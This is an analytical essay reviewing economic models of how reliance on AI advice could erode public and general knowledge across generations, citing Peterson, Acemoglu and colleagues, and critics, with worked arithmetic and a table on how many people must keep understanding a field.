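*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) represents everything worth knowing as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn nothing, buy an expensive sample from the whole curve, or buy a cheaper one from AI, which covers only the middle (within 0.75 standard deviations). The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People notice which source has been more rewarding lately, so they may return to the expensive one when public knowledge contains few rare ideas. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that current public knowledge is all there is to know.

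Peterson measures how far public knowledge ends up from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0.09 when AI costs the same as the traditional method, 0.22 when it is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it is half the price. (The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.)

The effect depends heavily on one generation replacing another. Without this turnover, public knowledge loses part of its tails and then stops changing. The effect also depends on the AI being narrow, and almost disappears if the AI covers two standard deviations. The assumption that the AI is narrow was more plausible for the chatbots of early 2024 than it is for an oracle. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points using tools from a distant branch of number theory, as Park describes, and such tools are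 not in the middle of the curve. People could still narrow what they know by asking an oracle only common questions, but describing that would take a different mathematical model.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a danger that comes from good advice. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.
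2. People who make an effort to learn produce both kinds. But they do it for the sake of their own case, because one person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit that person.
3. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so each generation has to replenish it.
4. AI gives people accurate advice about their own cases, so they make less effort and contribute less general knowledge.
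5. The next generation has less general knowledge, which makes effort less rewarding, so it makes even less.

Whether this spiral can reach zero depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third.

Setting the model's other constants to 1 shows where the 4 comes from. Let X be a small remaining stock of general knowledge. Without new effort, it shrinks to X/(1 + X) by the next generation, a loss of about X². If X is 0.01, people must replace about 0.0001. The reward for effort shrinks with the square root of X, so with an elasticity of ε, people supply effort of about X to the power of ε/2. If ε is 2, they supply about 0.01, far more than they need. If ε is 4, they supply about 0.0001, which matches the loss. If ε is 6, they supply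 about 0.000001, and the stock dwindles to nothing.

Above an elasticity of 4, a society with plenty of general knowledge can keep it as long as AI advice is only moderately accurate. Once the accuracy passes a threshold, general knowledge disappears, however much the society started with. Below 4 there is no such threshold, but more accurate advice still reduces the stock of general knowledge. In both cases, under a mild further assumption, better AI helps at first and then does harm. People end up with nothing as its accuracy increases without limit, and an AI oracle is close to that limit.

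Acemoglu and colleagues consider having a regulator add noise to the AI's advice, possibly after a period with no advice. Today's patients would then get worse advice for the sake of later ones. In the model, better sharing of what people discover always helps and doesn't have this drawback.

The first step in the mechanism is the most doubtful. If an oracle tells a doctor which drug to give and how much, she can prescribe it and cure the patient without knowing how it works. General knowledge is essential only when advice needs interpreting, and a good oracle might give advice that needs no interpretation.

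The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it. But they define "general knowledge" as how precisely public information identifies the truth, whether or not anybody can explain it. An oracle could therefore increase the stock by publishing correct answers while people's understanding disappeared. The model would capture understanding better if the stock were what people themselves grasp, which takes their own effort to maintain however much the oracle publishes.

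*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity. It discusses the best-known evidence, a drop of about a quarter in the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. This fits the model, but the same reasoning may have moved into private chats, and programmers may be spending the time they save on harder problems that also add to public knowledge. Another critic, Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model vanishes before the next arrives, leaving no older people to pass on what they know, and thinks that including them would change the main results.

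### How many people have to understand

Older people help only if they have someone to teach. Suppose 1,000 people understand a field, and each trains 0.9 successors on average. After ten generations, about 349 people would understand it (1,000 × 0.9¹⁰). These figures are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to the average number of successors.

| Successors per person | People left after ten generations |
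|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 904 |
| 0.9 | 349 |
| 0.7 | 28 |

At 25 years per generation, ten generations take 250 years, which leaves plenty of time to notice and train more people. But the losses won't be even, so the figure of 349 may give a false sense of security. Suppose the original 1,000 people are spread over 100 specialities, ten in each, and chance determines how many successors each person trains (a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.9). After ten generations, about 41 of the 100 specialities have nobody left. Even with an average of exactly 1, about 18 would have died out. In practice, people would move into an empty speciality if they saw that it mattered, but they would have to learn it from books or an oracle.

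Tasmania may be a historical example. Peterson mentions research on how its people lost a number of useful technologies over time. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributed the loss to the island's small population after rising seas cut it off from Australia. He argued that learners copy difficult skills imperfectly, and that a small group has fewer outstanding experts to learn from. Other researchers dispute his account, but if he is right, a skill can decline well before its last expert dies.

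Park thinks a mathematical community must be big enough to maintain standards that no individual could, such as the rule that a famous speaker must define her terms for a first-year student. He reports that in 2026 George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics and Chicago announced a 30% cut in its doctoral intake. He mainly blames budgets and institutional drift, though he thinks some people now also wonder why they should pay humans to do what machines can do. If Chicago's cut became permanent, it would begin to resemble a rate of 0.7 successors per person, though a single year's cut doesn't establish such a rate.

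The number of people needed also depends on why understanding matters. If it matters because somebody must be able to catch errors, a few hundred people per field might be enough, provided they work independently and train others. Everyone else still gets the full benefit. Karl is safer because the pharmacologist exists, even if he never meets her.

Self-determination probably requires many people who can judge an oracle's advice. If only 349 people can tell whether its advice about the climate makes sense, everyone else has to trust them instead of the machine. Voters would be better off if many teachers, journalists and interested amateurs understood enough to ask those 349 people awkward questions.

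If understanding is good in itself for the person who has it, other people can hardly share in that good. Karl may be glad that somebody knows why the odd numbers add up to squares, but he doesn't see why they do until he draws the dots. On this view, everyone who stops understanding things loses something, however many specialists remain. Most of these losses would be in ordinary matters that people used to work out for themselves, such as why the bread didn't rise, and wouldn't show up in a count of experts.

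Karl can ask the specialists for an explanation. He could also ask an oracle that explains its answers, even after the last specialist had gone, but then nobody could tell him whether its explanation was true.
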